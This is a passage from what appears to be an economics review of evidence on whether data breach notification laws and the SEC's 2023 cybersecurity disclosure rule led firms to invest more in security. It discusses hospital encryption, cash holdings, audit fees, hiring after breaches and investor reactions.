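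The longer analysis does not show that the effect disappeared. Its interval runs from a fall of 8.2% to a rise of 2.4%, so it still includes the 6.1% fall. Vaaler and Greenwood also estimate the effect for each year after a law, and find identity theft about 3% lower in the first year, 7% lower in the fifth and 9% lower in the tenth. None of these estimates is statistically significant. The uncertainty grows much faster than the estimated effect, and by the tenth year the interval runs from a 30% fall to a 17% rise.

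The yearly estimates are also all larger than the 3.1% overall figure, which should summarise them. This can happen when a regression's comparison group includes states with older laws, where the effect is still growing. Estimates from the newer method, which avoids this problem, again show no lasting significant effect. The evidence that identity theft fell is therefore fairly good for the early years and inconclusive afterwards.

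Vaaler and Greenwood defend their result on breaches by pointing to the early fall in identity theft. They argue that if firms had responded to other states' laws, comparing states would have hidden the effect on identity theft too. But the Federal Trade Commission's identity theft data can show an effect that the breach data miss. They record where the victim lives, which also determines whether a notification law applies, whereas the breach database often records where the firm is based.

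Identity theft could fall after notification laws even if firms don't invest more in security, because customers who receive a notice can protect themselves. Complaint counts may also understate the laws' effect on identity theft, since people who have just received a breach letter are probably more likely to notice fraud and report it.

### What flat breach numbers say about spending

Even a perfect count of breaches would measure security investment only indirectly, because breaches also depend on what attackers do. In the simple model of the firm's choice, a firm that raises its security spending from $100,000 to $200,000 reduces its yearly chance of a breach from 20% to 13.3%. If attackers respond with better tools, so that an unprotected firm's chance of a breach rises from 40% to 60%, the firm's chance returns to 20% even though it has doubled its spending.

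A national increase in attacks cannot explain Vaaler and Greenwood's result, because their year effects control for it. For attacks to explain the result, attackers would have to work harder against the firms that had improved their defences. That is plausible for a hospital or a credit bureau, whose data are worth the extra effort, but less so for a small shop, because criminals who want any card numbers they can get are more likely to move on to an easier target.

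Attackers moving on to firms in other states biases the statistics in the opposite direction, by making a law look more effective at preventing breaches than it is. Suppose two states have 100 breaches each, and a law in one makes its firms harder to attack. If ten breaches move to the other state, the first has 90 and the second has 110. A difference-in-differences study would estimate that the law prevented about 18% of breaches, although the total is still 200. This shift could account for part of Kim and colleagues' result. It matters less for a study of security investment, because the breaches would not have moved unless firms had improved their defences.

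Some security investment also raises the number of recorded breaches. A firm that installs a monitoring system may discover intrusions it would have missed, and then has to disclose them. Other investment limits the damage from a break-in without preventing it, so its effect would appear only in the number of records lost, where the estimates are least precise. Breach numbers could therefore stay flat even though more firms increased their cybersecurity investment after the laws, as Ashraf and Sunder found.

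The simple model also gives a rough idea of how much extra spending is compatible with the null result. The firm that starts at $100,000 would have to spend about $108,000 to match Vaaler and Greenwood's central estimate, about $162,000 to get the 24% fall in breaches at one end of their interval, and $300,000 to halve its breaches. Their result is therefore some evidence that the laws did not make firms triple their spending on effective prevention, provided that better reporting did not hide a fall in breaches, but it is consistent with both a 50% increase and no increase.

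## What firms spend money on when they must disclose

Disclosure laws may lead firms to spend more without making them harder to break into. A firm that would have to announce a breach can buy better defences, but it can also save cash for lawsuits or, after a breach, hire lawyers and buy advertising.

Much of the evidence on these choices comes from firms that have already had a breach. Some of their spending is a reaction to the attack and would have happened without any law. To find out whether a disclosure law changes investment, researchers have to look at how firms respond to it before any breach. The best example is encryption in American hospitals.

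### Encryption as a way to avoid disclosure

Many state notification laws exempt encrypted data, so a hospital that encrypts its patients' records can lose a laptop without notifying anyone. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, Miller and Tucker (2011) studied whether this exemption led hospitals to adopt encryption software. They followed 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008, using an annual survey of hospital IT systems.

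Some states gave encrypted data a blanket exemption from their notification laws, even if a thief also had the key. Other states had a narrower exemption or none. Some also excluded hospitals altogether because a federal health privacy law already covered them. Comparing hospitals across these groups of states shows what the hospitals were responding to.

| Type of state law | Hospitals using encryption before the law | After the law | Rise (from unrounded figures) |
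|---|---|---|---|
| Covers hospitals, blanket exemption | 38% | 52% | 13 points |
| Covers hospitals, no blanket exemption | 50% | 54% | 3.8 points |
| Excludes hospitals, blanket exemption | 47% | 54% | 7.9 points |
| Excludes hospitals, no blanket exemption | 50% | 58% | 7.4 points |

Where the law covered hospitals, encryption rose about nine points more in states with a blanket exemption. In Miller and Tucker's regression, which adjusts for differences between hospitals, the gap is 11 points. Where the law excluded hospitals, the exemption made almost no difference. This is consistent with hospitals adopting encryption to avoid having to notify patients.

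The figures also suggest that the duty to notify did little by itself to encourage encryption. Encryption rose by 3.8 points in states that made hospitals notify patients and offered no blanket exemption, and by more than seven points in states that didn't make hospitals notify anyone. The difference between those increases is not statistically significant.

The main result may simply reflect catching up. Hospitals in the blanket exemption states started well behind the rest, at 38%, and ended up level with them. The comparison with excluded hospitals does not rule this out, because those hospitals started at 47% or more and had less catching up to do.

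The survey also recorded only whether a hospital used encryption, so a hospital that encrypted one database counted the same as one that encrypted every laptop. The result is still among the more direct evidence that a disclosure law can change what organisations buy before they have a breach, although the hospitals bought encryption, the one product that would excuse them from disclosure.

### Whether encryption reduced data losses

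Miller and Tucker then examined whether hospitals with encryption lost less data. They used a list of publicly known breaches that volunteers at the Open Security Foundation compiled by monitoring the news and requesting records from state governments. On average, a hospital had a 1.9% chance of appearing on the list in a given year.

Comparing hospitals with and without encryption could mislead, because a hospital with especially valuable data may be more likely both to buy encryption and to lose data. Miller and Tucker therefore used the blanket exemption as an instrument, which is something that changes whether a hospital uses encryption but has no other connection with data losses. The exemption plausibly meets that condition because legislators mostly had banks and shops in mind when they wrote these laws.

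In its simplest form, the method divides one change by another:

effect of encryption on losses = change in losses due to the exemption ÷ change in encryption due to the exemption

Suppose, with invented figures, an exemption leads an extra 10% of hospitals to adopt encryption, and the yearly chance of a data loss across all hospitals falls by 0.1 percentage points. If the exemption affects losses only through encryption, the whole fall must come from those extra adopters. Their chance of a loss must have dropped by 0.1 ÷ 0.10, or one percentage point.

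Miller and Tucker used a more elaborate version of the instrumental-variable method, suited to yes-or-no outcomes, and found that encryption raised a hospital's yearly chance of a publicised data loss by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 1.9). Without the instrument, the estimated increase was 0.4 points.

The interval is too narrow to trust. If encryption adds 1.5 points to the chance of a loss, and the exemption raises encryption by 11 points, then the exemption adds only about 0.17 points, or fewer than two losses a year per 1,000 hospitals. In a sample of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.4 points between hospitals with an exemption and those without. The apparent precision must therefore come largely from the statistical model's assumptions. Miller and Tucker also tried a simpler model, which found effects in the same direction but of a size they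 call "implausibly large".

Miller and Tucker's data are better evidence that encryption failed to reduce losses noticeably than that it increased them. Exemptions should, if anything, have hidden some losses of encrypted data from the volunteers, making encryption look more effective than it was. When they removed 39 cases that came from official state databases, the estimate fell only slightly, to 1.2 points.

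The types of loss help explain the result. Hackers caused only about 2% of the medical breaches on the list. The rest involved lost equipment, stolen equipment or data, and fraud, often by employees. Encryption does not stop a clerk who is allowed to read patient records from selling them. Miller and Tucker found increases in losses from missing equipment and fraud, but not from theft. They suggest that staff may have become careless with laptops they thought were safe, and that managers may have relaxed control over who could read the data. They describe both as speculative.

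In August 2006 a thief stole a laptop from a nurse's car in Detroit with the details of 28,400 patients of Troy Beaumont Hospital. The data was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer, so the encryption was useless. Under a blanket exemption for encrypted data, a hospital could keep quiet about a loss like this. Later laws that require notice if the thief also obtains the key cover such cases, and Kesari linked these provisions to less identity theft.

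Encryption could still have protected patients, because Miller and Tucker counted losses rather than the harm that followed. A stolen laptop counts as a loss in their data even if encryption keeps anyone from reading the patient records on it. Encryption could therefore be worth buying even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

### Buying tools without using them properly

Miller and Tucker point out that hospitals that buy encryption mainly to qualify for an exemption may also install it less thoroughly. Angst, Block and colleagues studied this problem more generally in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), using data on more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013.

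They distinguish substantive adoption, where an organisation builds a security tool into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, where it has the tool mainly to satisfy outsiders. They compare symbolic adoption to a house with an alarm company's sticker in the window but no alarm. In a hospital, it might mean keeping an outdated form of wireless encryption or installing a system without training anyone to use it.

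Angst and colleagues found that security investment reduced breaches only at the substantive adopters, and the benefits took time to appear. At the symbolic adopters, more investment was associated with a higher likelihood of a breach. If this is right, a law could raise security budgets at every hospital but reduce breaches at only some of them.

Angst and colleagues did not observe how the hospitals used their tools. They used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over the years, and then interpreted the groups as symbolic and substantive adopters. The hospitals they call symbolic tended to be older, smaller, for-profit, religious or slow to adopt new IT, and to belong to smaller hospital groups. A small hospital with an ageing network might have more breaches for reasons unrelated to symbolic adoption. Angst and colleagues had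 also predicted that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, but found the reverse.

The distinction is still useful because most measures of security investment cannot detect it. A survey that records whether a hospital has encryption, or a job advert for a security analyst, shows that an organisation acquired something but not how well it used it. Murciano-Goroff's server records have less of this problem because they show which software was running.

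### Saving cash and paying auditors

Two studies of listed companies also measure responses to the notification laws themselves, and neither found money going to security.

In *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*, Boasiako and Keefe (2021) found that companies held more cash after their state passed a law requiring them to disclose data breaches. Their data cover 1997 to 2015 and exclude banks, insurers and utilities. The average company's cash and easy-to-sell securities were worth about 20% of its assets, and the laws raised this share by 0.76 percentage points. A company with $1 billion in assets would hold an extra $7.6 million. The increase came mainly from small companies, young companies and companies that paid no dividends, which would find it hardest to borrow after an expensive breach.

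This and the increase in tax planning after the laws both suggest that managers were preparing to absorb the cost of a breach rather than prevent one. Insurance is an imperfect substitute for cash because, as Boasiako and Keefe note, no policy covers damage to a company's reputation.

The timing leaves some doubt about whether the laws caused the increase. Boasiako and Keefe also estimated the effect year by year, and found cash holdings 0.60 points higher in the year before a law, 0.82 in the year of the law and 0.91 in the year after. The figures before the law are not statistically significant, and they conclude that companies reacted only afterwards. But the steady rise could equally mean that companies in these states were already building up cash for some other reason.

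Guo and Fluharty (2024), in *Mandatory Disclosure of Negative Events and Auditor Behavior*, found that notification laws also raised audit fees by 6%, or about $126,000 a year for an average company. They compared listed companies outside finance and healthcare in states with and without the laws from 2002 to 2017.

Higher audit fees would count as a kind of security investment if auditors used the money to check companies' computer systems more carefully. Guo and Fluharty looked for signs of extra work, such as fewer corrections to published accounts or longer audits, and found none. They conclude that auditors were charging for extra risk. A client's breach can damage its auditor's reputation, as happened to EY after the Equifax breach, and it can put managers under pressure to manipulate the company's accounts.

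A fee gives a company no reason to improve its security if it must pay the same amount however good that security is. In the simple model of the firm's choice, a fixed cost of $126,000 would not change the best level of security spending. The fee encourages investment only if safer companies pay less, as with the higher interest rates that lenders charged. There is a little evidence that they do, since fees rose less at companies whose boards had a committee for risk, compliance or technology, and more in industries with high cyber risk. A board committee can lead to better security, but setting one up does not by itself prevent intrusions.

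Both studies classify companies by the state of their headquarters, so the residence problem probably makes the effects look smaller than they are.

### Advertising and IT spending after a hospital breach

Companies' behaviour after a breach is easier to observe but is weaker evidence about disclosure laws. *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* (Choi and Johnson, 2018) compared 72 hospitals that reported a breach between 2011 and 2014 with similar hospitals that did not. The breached hospitals spent 64% more on advertising in the year of the breach and 79% more over two years.

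Choi and Johnson give the 95% interval for the one-year figure as 7.2% to 252%. The upper limit appears to be a mistake. Their model estimates a ratio of 1.64, and an interval around it that starts at 1.072 should end at about 2.52, an increase of 152%. Even the corrected interval is very wide.

A bigger problem is that the study does not measure how much each hospital's advertising changed. It compares breached hospitals with others in the same years without adjusting for what they spent before the breach, so the breached hospitals may already have been heavy advertisers. Choi and Johnson matched them with hospitals of similar size, revenue and type, but hospitals alike in these respects could easily differ in how much they advertise.

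Breached hospitals spent an average of about $817,000 on advertising in the year of the breach, compared with $568,000 at the matched hospitals. These figures cover traditional media such as television, radio and newspapers, but not online advertising. If the breach caused the difference, breached hospitals spent an average of about $249,000 more on trying to keep patients, enough to pay for several security staff.

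Hospitals also seem to spend more on IT after a breach. Lee and Choi (2021), in *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, cite earlier research that found this, and they found a similar pattern in their own data on Californian hospitals from 2012 to 2016. Average spending on IT staff rose by 84% at hospitals that had a breach during the period and by 24% at those that did not. The gap was much smaller for IT equipment and services, where spending rose by 87% at hospitals that had a breach and by 79% at the others.

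These are simple averages, and they don't separate spending before a breach from spending after it. The breached hospitals were also larger and far more likely to train doctors, so they may have been expanding their IT departments anyway. IT spending also isn't the same as security investment. A hospital that installs a new system for patient records increases its IT budget and may create another target for thieves.

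Listed companies also appear to save money after a breach. Boasiako and Keefe examined 329 companies that disclosed a breach between 2005 and 2018, and found that their cash holdings, as a share of assets, were three percentage points higher than those of other companies. The difference shrank to between 1.5 and 2.1 points when they weighted the other companies to resemble the breached ones more closely.

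The breached companies also raised less money from investors and lenders. Their capital spending was lower by 11.8% of the average, and their spending on acquisitions by 52%. Capital spending includes buildings and machinery, so the fall does not show that they neglected security. But it suggests that a breach can leave a company with less money for large projects, which could include replacing old computer systems.

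### Who firms hire after a breach

Job adverts allow a more direct comparison between security and damage control. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) matched a list of breaches with American online job adverts from 2010 to 2020. It compared 1,435 breached organisations with about 88,000 others over the six months before and after each breach became public.

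The table compares advertisements for cybersecurity jobs with those for legal and public relations jobs. It gives the increase in the chance that a firm advertised at least one such job in a given month.

| Period | Cybersecurity jobs | Legal and public relations jobs |
|---|---|---|
| First three months after the announcement | +1.3 points | +1.5 points |
| Next three months | +3.4 points | +4.0 points |
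| Average effect, from a separate regression | +2.1 points | +2.1 points |

The effect is small. Breached firms advertised a cybersecurity job in about 25% of months over the whole period, and an increase of 2.1 percentage points adds roughly one such month every four years. An earlier working paper from the project, *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), found that firms hired public relations staff more quickly than security staff. That makes sense, because journalists call on the day of the announcement, while a network review can take months. In the later version, which combines public relations with legal jobs, the difference in timing is too small to be meaningful.

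Although the percentages are equal, the numbers of adverts differ. After a breach, firms posted an average of 4.9 cybersecurity adverts a month, compared with 0.9 for legal and public relations jobs. Bana and colleagues estimate that the breach added about 0.4 cybersecurity adverts a month, and they found no significant change in the number of legal and public relations adverts. Firms therefore seem to have recruited more people for security than for damage control. But they can also hire outside law firms, publicity agencies and security consultants, which these figures don't include.

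Bana and colleagues count some jobs as cybersecurity that are only loosely connected with it, such as database administrators, computer systems analysts and network support staff. However, when they looked at each occupation separately, adverts for information security analysts also rose. Adverts for network architects, who design systems, did not rise, and Bana and colleagues infer that firms were more interested in detecting threats than in preventing them. Detection is still a security investment, and one that a notification duty might otherwise discourage.

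Firms were 3.6 percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job after hacking or card fraud. They were no more likely to do so after losing paper documents or portable devices, and their legal and public relations hiring did not rise either. This makes it more likely that the attacks themselves caused the extra hiring.

### Whether publicity changes the response

The hiring data include only breaches that became public, but Bana and colleagues compared those that attracted a lot of attention with those that attracted little. After breaches with heavy news coverage, the chance of a cybersecurity job advert rose by 6.6 percentage points, while legal and public relations hiring did not change significantly. Sorting breaches by the number of Google searches gave a similar rise of 6.0 points. After little-noticed breaches, cybersecurity hiring rose slightly, and legal and public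 relations hiring rose by a similar amount.

This finding runs against the fear that press coverage would make firms spend their money on publicity. It is also the closest the evidence on breached firms comes to measuring an effect of disclosure. However, the worst breaches may attract more coverage and also leave firms with the most to repair. Bana and colleagues reply that, apart from the 21 largest breaches, the amount of coverage had almost no relation to the number of records exposed. But a breach can be serious in other ways, for example if it reveals that a firm had no working defences.

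If the result reflects publicity, disclosure laws could push breached firms to hire security staff. They would do so only after a firm's first breach, and only for the minority of breaches that the public notices.

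## What the SEC's guidance and 2023 rule changed

If disclosure showed investors which companies were poorly protected, they could sell the shares, demand a higher return or question the directors. Managers who expected this would have a reason to spend more on security beforehand. Share prices usually fall only slightly when a company announces a breach, but the SEC's 2023 rule also makes companies describe their precautions every year, so investors can judge a company's security before a breach happens.

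### What companies have to disclose

The SEC's 2011 and 2018 guidance left most disclosure decisions to companies. According to Uyeda's *Statement on the Final Rule* (2023), the 2018 document explained how existing duties to discuss risk factors, financial results, the business and the board's oversight could cover cybersecurity. It also stressed that companies need internal procedures for deciding what to disclose, and that insiders must not trade on news of an incident before it is public. Neither document created a separate section for cybersecurity or a deadline for reporting an incident.

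Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K has required a company to describe the main aspects of a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The deadline runs from that judgement, not from the discovery of the incident, but the company may not delay the judgement unreasonably. It can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. It can postpone the whole report only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

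In Item 1C of the annual report, companies must describe how they identify and manage cybersecurity risks, whether they use outside assessors, how the board oversees these risks, and which managers are responsible and their expertise. The rule covers a company's processes "if any", so companies do not have to adopt any. They also do not have to disclose their security budget, the number of security staff or the results of any tests. Investors must therefore infer whether a company spends enough from its description of committees and procedures.

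### The SEC's reasons for the rule

Gerding (2023), who headed the SEC division that reviews company filings, described the rule's purpose in *Cybersecurity Disclosure* as giving investors timely, consistent and comparable information. The SEC did not present higher security spending as the aim. The release that accompanied the final rule called it "indifferent as to whether and to what degree" a company manages cybersecurity risk, as SEC Commissioner Peirce (2023) notes in her dissent, *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*.

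The economic argument for the rule was mainly about share prices. In its 2022 proposal, the SEC cited data showing that companies in 2020 took an average of 44 days to discover a breach and another 53 days (median 37) to disclose it. Anyone who bought shares in the meantime probably paid too much. Faster disclosure reduces this overpayment even if the company doesn't improve its security.

Outside the agency, supporters such as the Atlantic Council hoped for better security. Some opponents expected companies to change their behaviour for the worse. Peirce quoted a warning from the New York Stock Exchange that the disclosure items could become "de facto minimum standards", and she feared that companies would imitate one another instead of fighting threats as they saw fit. A badly protected company could still improve its security through imitation, provided that it copied its competitors'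 precautions and not only the wording of their disclosures.

### What the guidance produced

Companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the 2011 guidance. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) reviews research on annual reports from 2007 to 2018 by Gao and colleagues, who found that more companies discussed cyber risk and did so at greater length. Much of the new text was generic. Research by Musaib Ashraf, which Peirce also cites, found that companies' warnings became less distinctive and closer to the wording of the SEC's guidance, although shareholders found distinctive warnings more informative.

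The extra text may have made the warnings less useful. According to Haapamäki and Sihvonen, Li and colleagues found that the few companies that mentioned cyber risk before 2011 were more likely to suffer an incident later, and that this link weakened after the guidance. Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 companies warn of cyber risk. Four of those 10 are later breached, as are nine of the other 90, so the risk is 40% with a warning and 10% without one. If 60 of the silent companies add the same warning, and six of them are later breached, the risk among companies with a warning falls to 14%. Investors can then learn little from a warning, even though the number of breaches is the same.

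Investors did take some notice of what companies wrote after a breach. Chen and colleagues, whose work Haapamäki and Sihvonen also review, found that a breached company's shares fell if it did not expand its discussion of cyber risk in its next annual report, but not if it did. Investors therefore put pressure on companies to disclose more, but a company could satisfy them by adding a few paragraphs, which costs far less than improving its defences.

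### Attacks that companies kept quiet

The guidance also left companies room not to disclose attacks. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied attacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2015, and summarise their results in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They separated attacks that companies disclosed themselves from attacks that companies knew about but withheld until someone else revealed them.

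| | First three days | First month |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the attack | −0.3% | −0.72% |
| Outsiders revealed it | −1.5% | −3.56% |

For a company worth $1 billion, the fall in market value over a month comes to about $7 million for an attack it disclosed and $36 million for one it withheld. Part of the gap may be punishment for the concealment, since investors who learn that managers hid one problem may suspect others. But Amir and colleagues also found that the withheld attacks were more serious, judged both by companies' own damage estimates and by an index based on the type and amount of data stolen.

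Studies of disclosed breaches therefore probably understate how much investors care. If a quarter of all attacks were ones that companies hid, the average fall in share price over a month would be about 1.4%, twice the figure for disclosed attacks alone. Neither the hidden nor the disclosed group includes attacks that never came to light.

Amir and colleagues estimate that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that one had happened. The reasoning is that silence protects the share price less when investors already suspect an attack. Suppose an attack would reduce a company's market value by $20 million. If investors put the chance of an attack at 2%, the market value has already fallen by $0.4 million, and silence avoids a further fall of $19.6 million. If they put it at 40%, the value has already fallen by $8 million and silence avoids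 a further fall of $12 million, while the risk of exposure has probably grown.

A company that can hide its worst attacks has less reason to pay to prevent them. Item 1.05 could therefore raise security investment by making concealment harder, even if investors react no more strongly to each attack than before. But companies still decide for themselves whether an incident is material, and immateriality was already the most common reason they gave for not disclosing. The companies that kept attacks quiet also tended to have fewer analysts following them and weaker governance, so outsiders are less likely to challenge any doubtful judgement they make.

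### The first Item 1C sections

Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined the first year of the new annual sections. They began with 5,248 reports filed in 2024, removed companies with too little financial data as well as funds, shell companies and similar entities, and kept 3,440. They then measured three features of each Item 1C section:

- its length, which averaged 739 words
- its "bloat", the share of the text that disappeared when a language model summarised it, which averaged 59%
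- its specificity, the number of names, dates, figures and similar details per word, which averaged about five per 100 words

Haapamäki and Sihvonen sorted the cybersecurity sentences in each report by topic, compared Item 1C with the older section on risk factors, and found that most of the text in Item 1C was new.

| Topic | Risk factors, 2023 | Risk factors, 2024 | Item 1C, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
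| Threats and their possible effects | 75.7% | 76.1% | 13.3% |
| Processes for managing risk | 16.3% | 16.2% | 42.6% |
| Board oversight | 1.1% | 1.0% | 20.4% |
| Management's role | 1.0% | 0.9% | 12.9% |
| Oversight of suppliers | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Other | 0.6% | 0.6% | 5.7% |

The typical company kept its about 26 sentences on cyber risk and added 29 in Item 1C. The rule therefore made companies describe things they had previously left out, mainly who is responsible for security and how those people report to the board.

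The descriptions varied a good deal, but not in ways investors would want. Companies worth more than $10 billion wrote about 900 words, while those worth less than $10 million wrote about 500. Companies also wrote descriptions similar in length and specificity to those of their closest competitors. Those whose reports contained more legal language wrote shorter and vaguer sections, perhaps to give future plaintiffs less to use against them. Clients of the four largest audit firms wrote slightly more specific descriptions, though this result is statistically weak. Together, these factors explain only 16% to 18% of the variation.

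A company's security record made almost no difference to how much it wrote. Companies that had previously disclosed an attack wrote 1.4% more than others, or about ten words. The margin of error runs from roughly 20 words fewer to 40 words more, so any difference is probably small. Companies with known weaknesses in their IT controls also wrote about as much as others. Technology companies wrote about 11% more, although the paper's abstract lists being a technology company among the factors with no influence. Their sections were no more specific.

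Length and specificity do not show how good the described security is. A company with weak defences could honestly describe them in 739 words, and a careful reader might notice the weakness. Still, if companies with control weaknesses had felt obliged to explain them, their sections would probably have differed from those of other companies. Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that the rule set a common minimum for what companies write, which removed the special pressure on breached companies to explain themselves.

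### Whether investors noticed

Haapamäki and Sihvonen looked for a reaction in three places. They started with 1,204 reports, none filed within days of the company's earnings announcement, and measured how far each share price moved relative to the market over three days. They ignored whether the price rose or fell, because a detailed section could contain good news or bad. Prices moved no more around long or specific sections than around short or vague ones, and trading volumes showed no pattern either. The same was true of companies with past incidents and of industries with high cyber risk.

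This test compares sections with one another, so it would miss a reaction that was equally strong for every company. It also covers only a few days, so it would miss, for example, a pension fund that read Item 1C and raised the subject at its next meeting with the directors without selling any shares. Large investors seem to have some influence on the text, since companies with more institutional owners wrote longer sections. But a company with many such owners (the 75th percentile) wrote only about 36 words more than one with few (the 25th percentile), and the extra words did not make the section more specific.

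Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied earnings calls, in which stock analysts question managers about results. They compared the first nine months of 2023 with the same months of 2024 at 345 companies that had discussed cybersecurity in these calls. Using foreign companies as the comparison group, they found no significant increase in questions about cybersecurity at American companies. However, foreign companies that list their shares in the United States must make similar disclosures, so the rule may have affected both groups if the comparison group included many of them.

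Third, they counted how often people downloaded corrections to annual reports. Some companies had forgotten Item 1C and later filed it by itself, so downloads of those corrections should reflect interest in cybersecurity alone. Relative to the original reports, people downloaded these corrections about 25% more than others, but there were only 11 of them. The margin of error runs from 14% less to about 80% more, so this test provides very little evidence.

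The price test, the strongest of the three, shows no sign that investors used the first Item 1C sections to tell well-protected companies from poorly protected ones. Haapamäki and Sihvonen warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single year and note that annual reports often confirm what investors already know from faster sources, such as incident reports on Form 8-K.

### Faster reports of incidents

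The evidence on incident reports is more favourable to the rule. Bell's doctoral thesis, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), finds that companies became more likely to report incidents on Form 8-K after the rule. Reports on this form come sooner than those made through other channels, so investors now hear of breaches far more quickly after discovery. The average delay was 53 days in the 2020 data that the SEC cited.

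Bell finds that the early reports are shorter and less specific than before, as one would expect when companies have to report before they finish investigating. They are also more likely to discuss whether the incident is material and to have a follow-up. Investors nevertheless react more strongly to incidents reported on Form 8-K than to those disclosed in other ways, even after Bell adjusts for severity. Bell observed this throughout the period studied, including the years before the rule, so the rule did not create the stronger reaction. It did lead companies to report more incidents on Form 8-K.

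Part of the share price reaction to a breach may not last. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite research by Gordon and colleagues in which share prices fell further after breaches reported on Form 8-K, but also recovered more. If managers care about the share price over a year, a sharp fall followed by a recovery gives them little extra reason to invest in security. The fall matters more to an executive who is about to sell shares or raise money.

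Few companies have faced this reaction. Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared* reports that FGS Global, a communications firm, counted only 43 companies that disclosed a cyber incident on Form 8-K between December 2023 and September 2024. Their shares fell by an average of 0.7% on the first day and 2.1% over the first week, although shares in 16 of the 43 rose by more than 0.5%. One of the worst cases was VF Corp., the owner of The North Face, whose shares fell almost 8% in a day after an attack disrupted its online orders just before Christmas.

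The 5,248 companies in Haapamäki and Sihvonen's initial sample filed 43 reports in just over nine months, so about 1% of companies report an incident each year. For a company worth $1 billion, a 2.1% fall in share price is a loss of $21 million, and a 1% chance of it amounts to an expected loss of about $210,000 a year. Much of that loss comes from the attack itself and would exist without any rule. The share price falls are also not adjusted for movements in the whole market. Even so, this rough estimate suggests that Item 1.05 gives a typical company a reason to spend tens of thousands of dollars more a year on security, not millions.

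Peirce suggested in her dissent that early reports might also make attacks more harmful. Intruders can learn from a report that the company has found them and how much damage they have done, which helps them set a ransom. A report can also attract other attackers while the company is busy responding. If so, the rule would give companies another reason to prevent attacks, but only by making the attacks worse.

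### Companies that choose to disclose their spending

The best evidence that investors can reward security is the finding in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* that companies could raise money more cheaply after disclosing their security investments. The study, from the journal Information Systems Research, follows 1,933 listed companies from 2006 to 2018 and finds savings on money from both shareholders and lenders. It combines the two costs in the usual way:

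cost of capital = (equity ÷ total) × return shareholders require + (debt ÷ total) × interest rate × (1 − tax rate)

A hypothetical company with $800 million in equity and $200 million in debt has a cost of capital of 7.99% if its shareholders require 9%, its lenders charge 5% and it pays tax at 21%. If disclosure persuades shareholders to accept 8.8% and lenders to accept 4.9%, the cost falls to 7.81%, which saves the company almost $1.8 million a year on its $1 billion of capital. Because this saving recurs and does not depend on a breach, it could be a stronger incentive than a brief fall in the share price.

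The benefit was larger when a company's wording differed more from its competitors', when more analysts followed the company, and when it had invested more in security. The last finding suggests that analysts look beyond the announcement, which would make it hard for a company to get the full benefit by writing about security without investing in it.

But even if companies benefit from choosing to disclose, requiring disclosure may not have the same effect. Companies with good security have more to gain from talking about it, so those that volunteer the information differ from those that don't. Disclosure is valuable partly because other companies stay silent. Suppose lenders would add 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate of a well-protected company and 0.3 points for a poorly protected one, but can't tell them apart and charge both 0.2. A well-protected company that proves its security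 is good saves 0.1 points. If a rule then makes every company publish a similar account of its committees and procedures, lenders again can't tell them apart and charge both 0.2.

A mandate could still work if the required statements revealed real differences in companies' security. The poorly protected company would then pay 0.3 points and could save 0.2 by improving its security, a better incentive than under voluntary disclosure. But the first Item 1C sections do not seem to reveal enough to create that incentive, since they looked much the same whether or not a company had weak IT controls.

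The SEC letters used in the study partly address the selection problem, because a letter can lead a company to disclose investments it would otherwise have kept private. But a company that receives one may also correct other parts of its report or review its finances more carefully, and investors could be rewarding those changes. Item 1C also does not require the statements about investment that the study examines.

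### Effects inside the company

Having to disclose its security practices could change a company even if no investor reads the disclosure, because someone has to find out what to write. Haapamäki and Sihvonen interviewed four practitioners: a research chief and a board member from two listed security companies, the head of a cybersecurity industry association, and a finance chief who sits on an audit committee. The practitioners thought companies treated Item 1C as a legal obligation rather than a chance to inform investors. They thought its main value was internal, because it made companies write down who is responsible for security and helped boards hold those people to account. Aalto University's summary of the research, *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity*, adds that the rule made cyber risks more visible to senior managers.

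Similarly, security officers from various organisations told Berkeley researchers in 2007 that having to notify people of breaches had given them more authority. Disclosure could plausibly raise spending this way, since a director who must sign a description of the company's monitoring may ask whether the monitoring exists. But four interviews can't show how often this happens, and three of the four practitioners work for the security industry, which benefits if companies take security seriously. One of them also worried that small companies would measure themselves against unrealistic reports from large ones.

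Better documentation is at most a small part of security investment. Peirce cites the SEC's estimate that affected companies would together pay about $16 million a year for outside professional help with the disclosures, and a commenter's estimate that the original proposal would cost up to $308 million a year. Those totals average about $3,000 and $59,000 for each of 5,248 companies. Most of that money would pay for lawyers and drafting, and a company with a small security team might have to take some of it from the budget that also pays for its defences.

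Neither Haapamäki and Sihvonen nor Bell measured security budgets or hiring. Research on the 2023 rule has so far focused on what companies write and how markets respond, so it can't show whether spending rose. The rule's timing would allow a better test. Item 1C first applied to financial years ending on or after December 15, 2023, so a company whose year ends in November had to comply almost a year later than one whose year ends in December. Researchers could compare the two groups' adverts for security jobs during 2024, as others have done for breached firms. The comparison would miss any hiring companies did in advance, because all of them had known about the rule since July 2023.

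### Enforcement and the future of the rule

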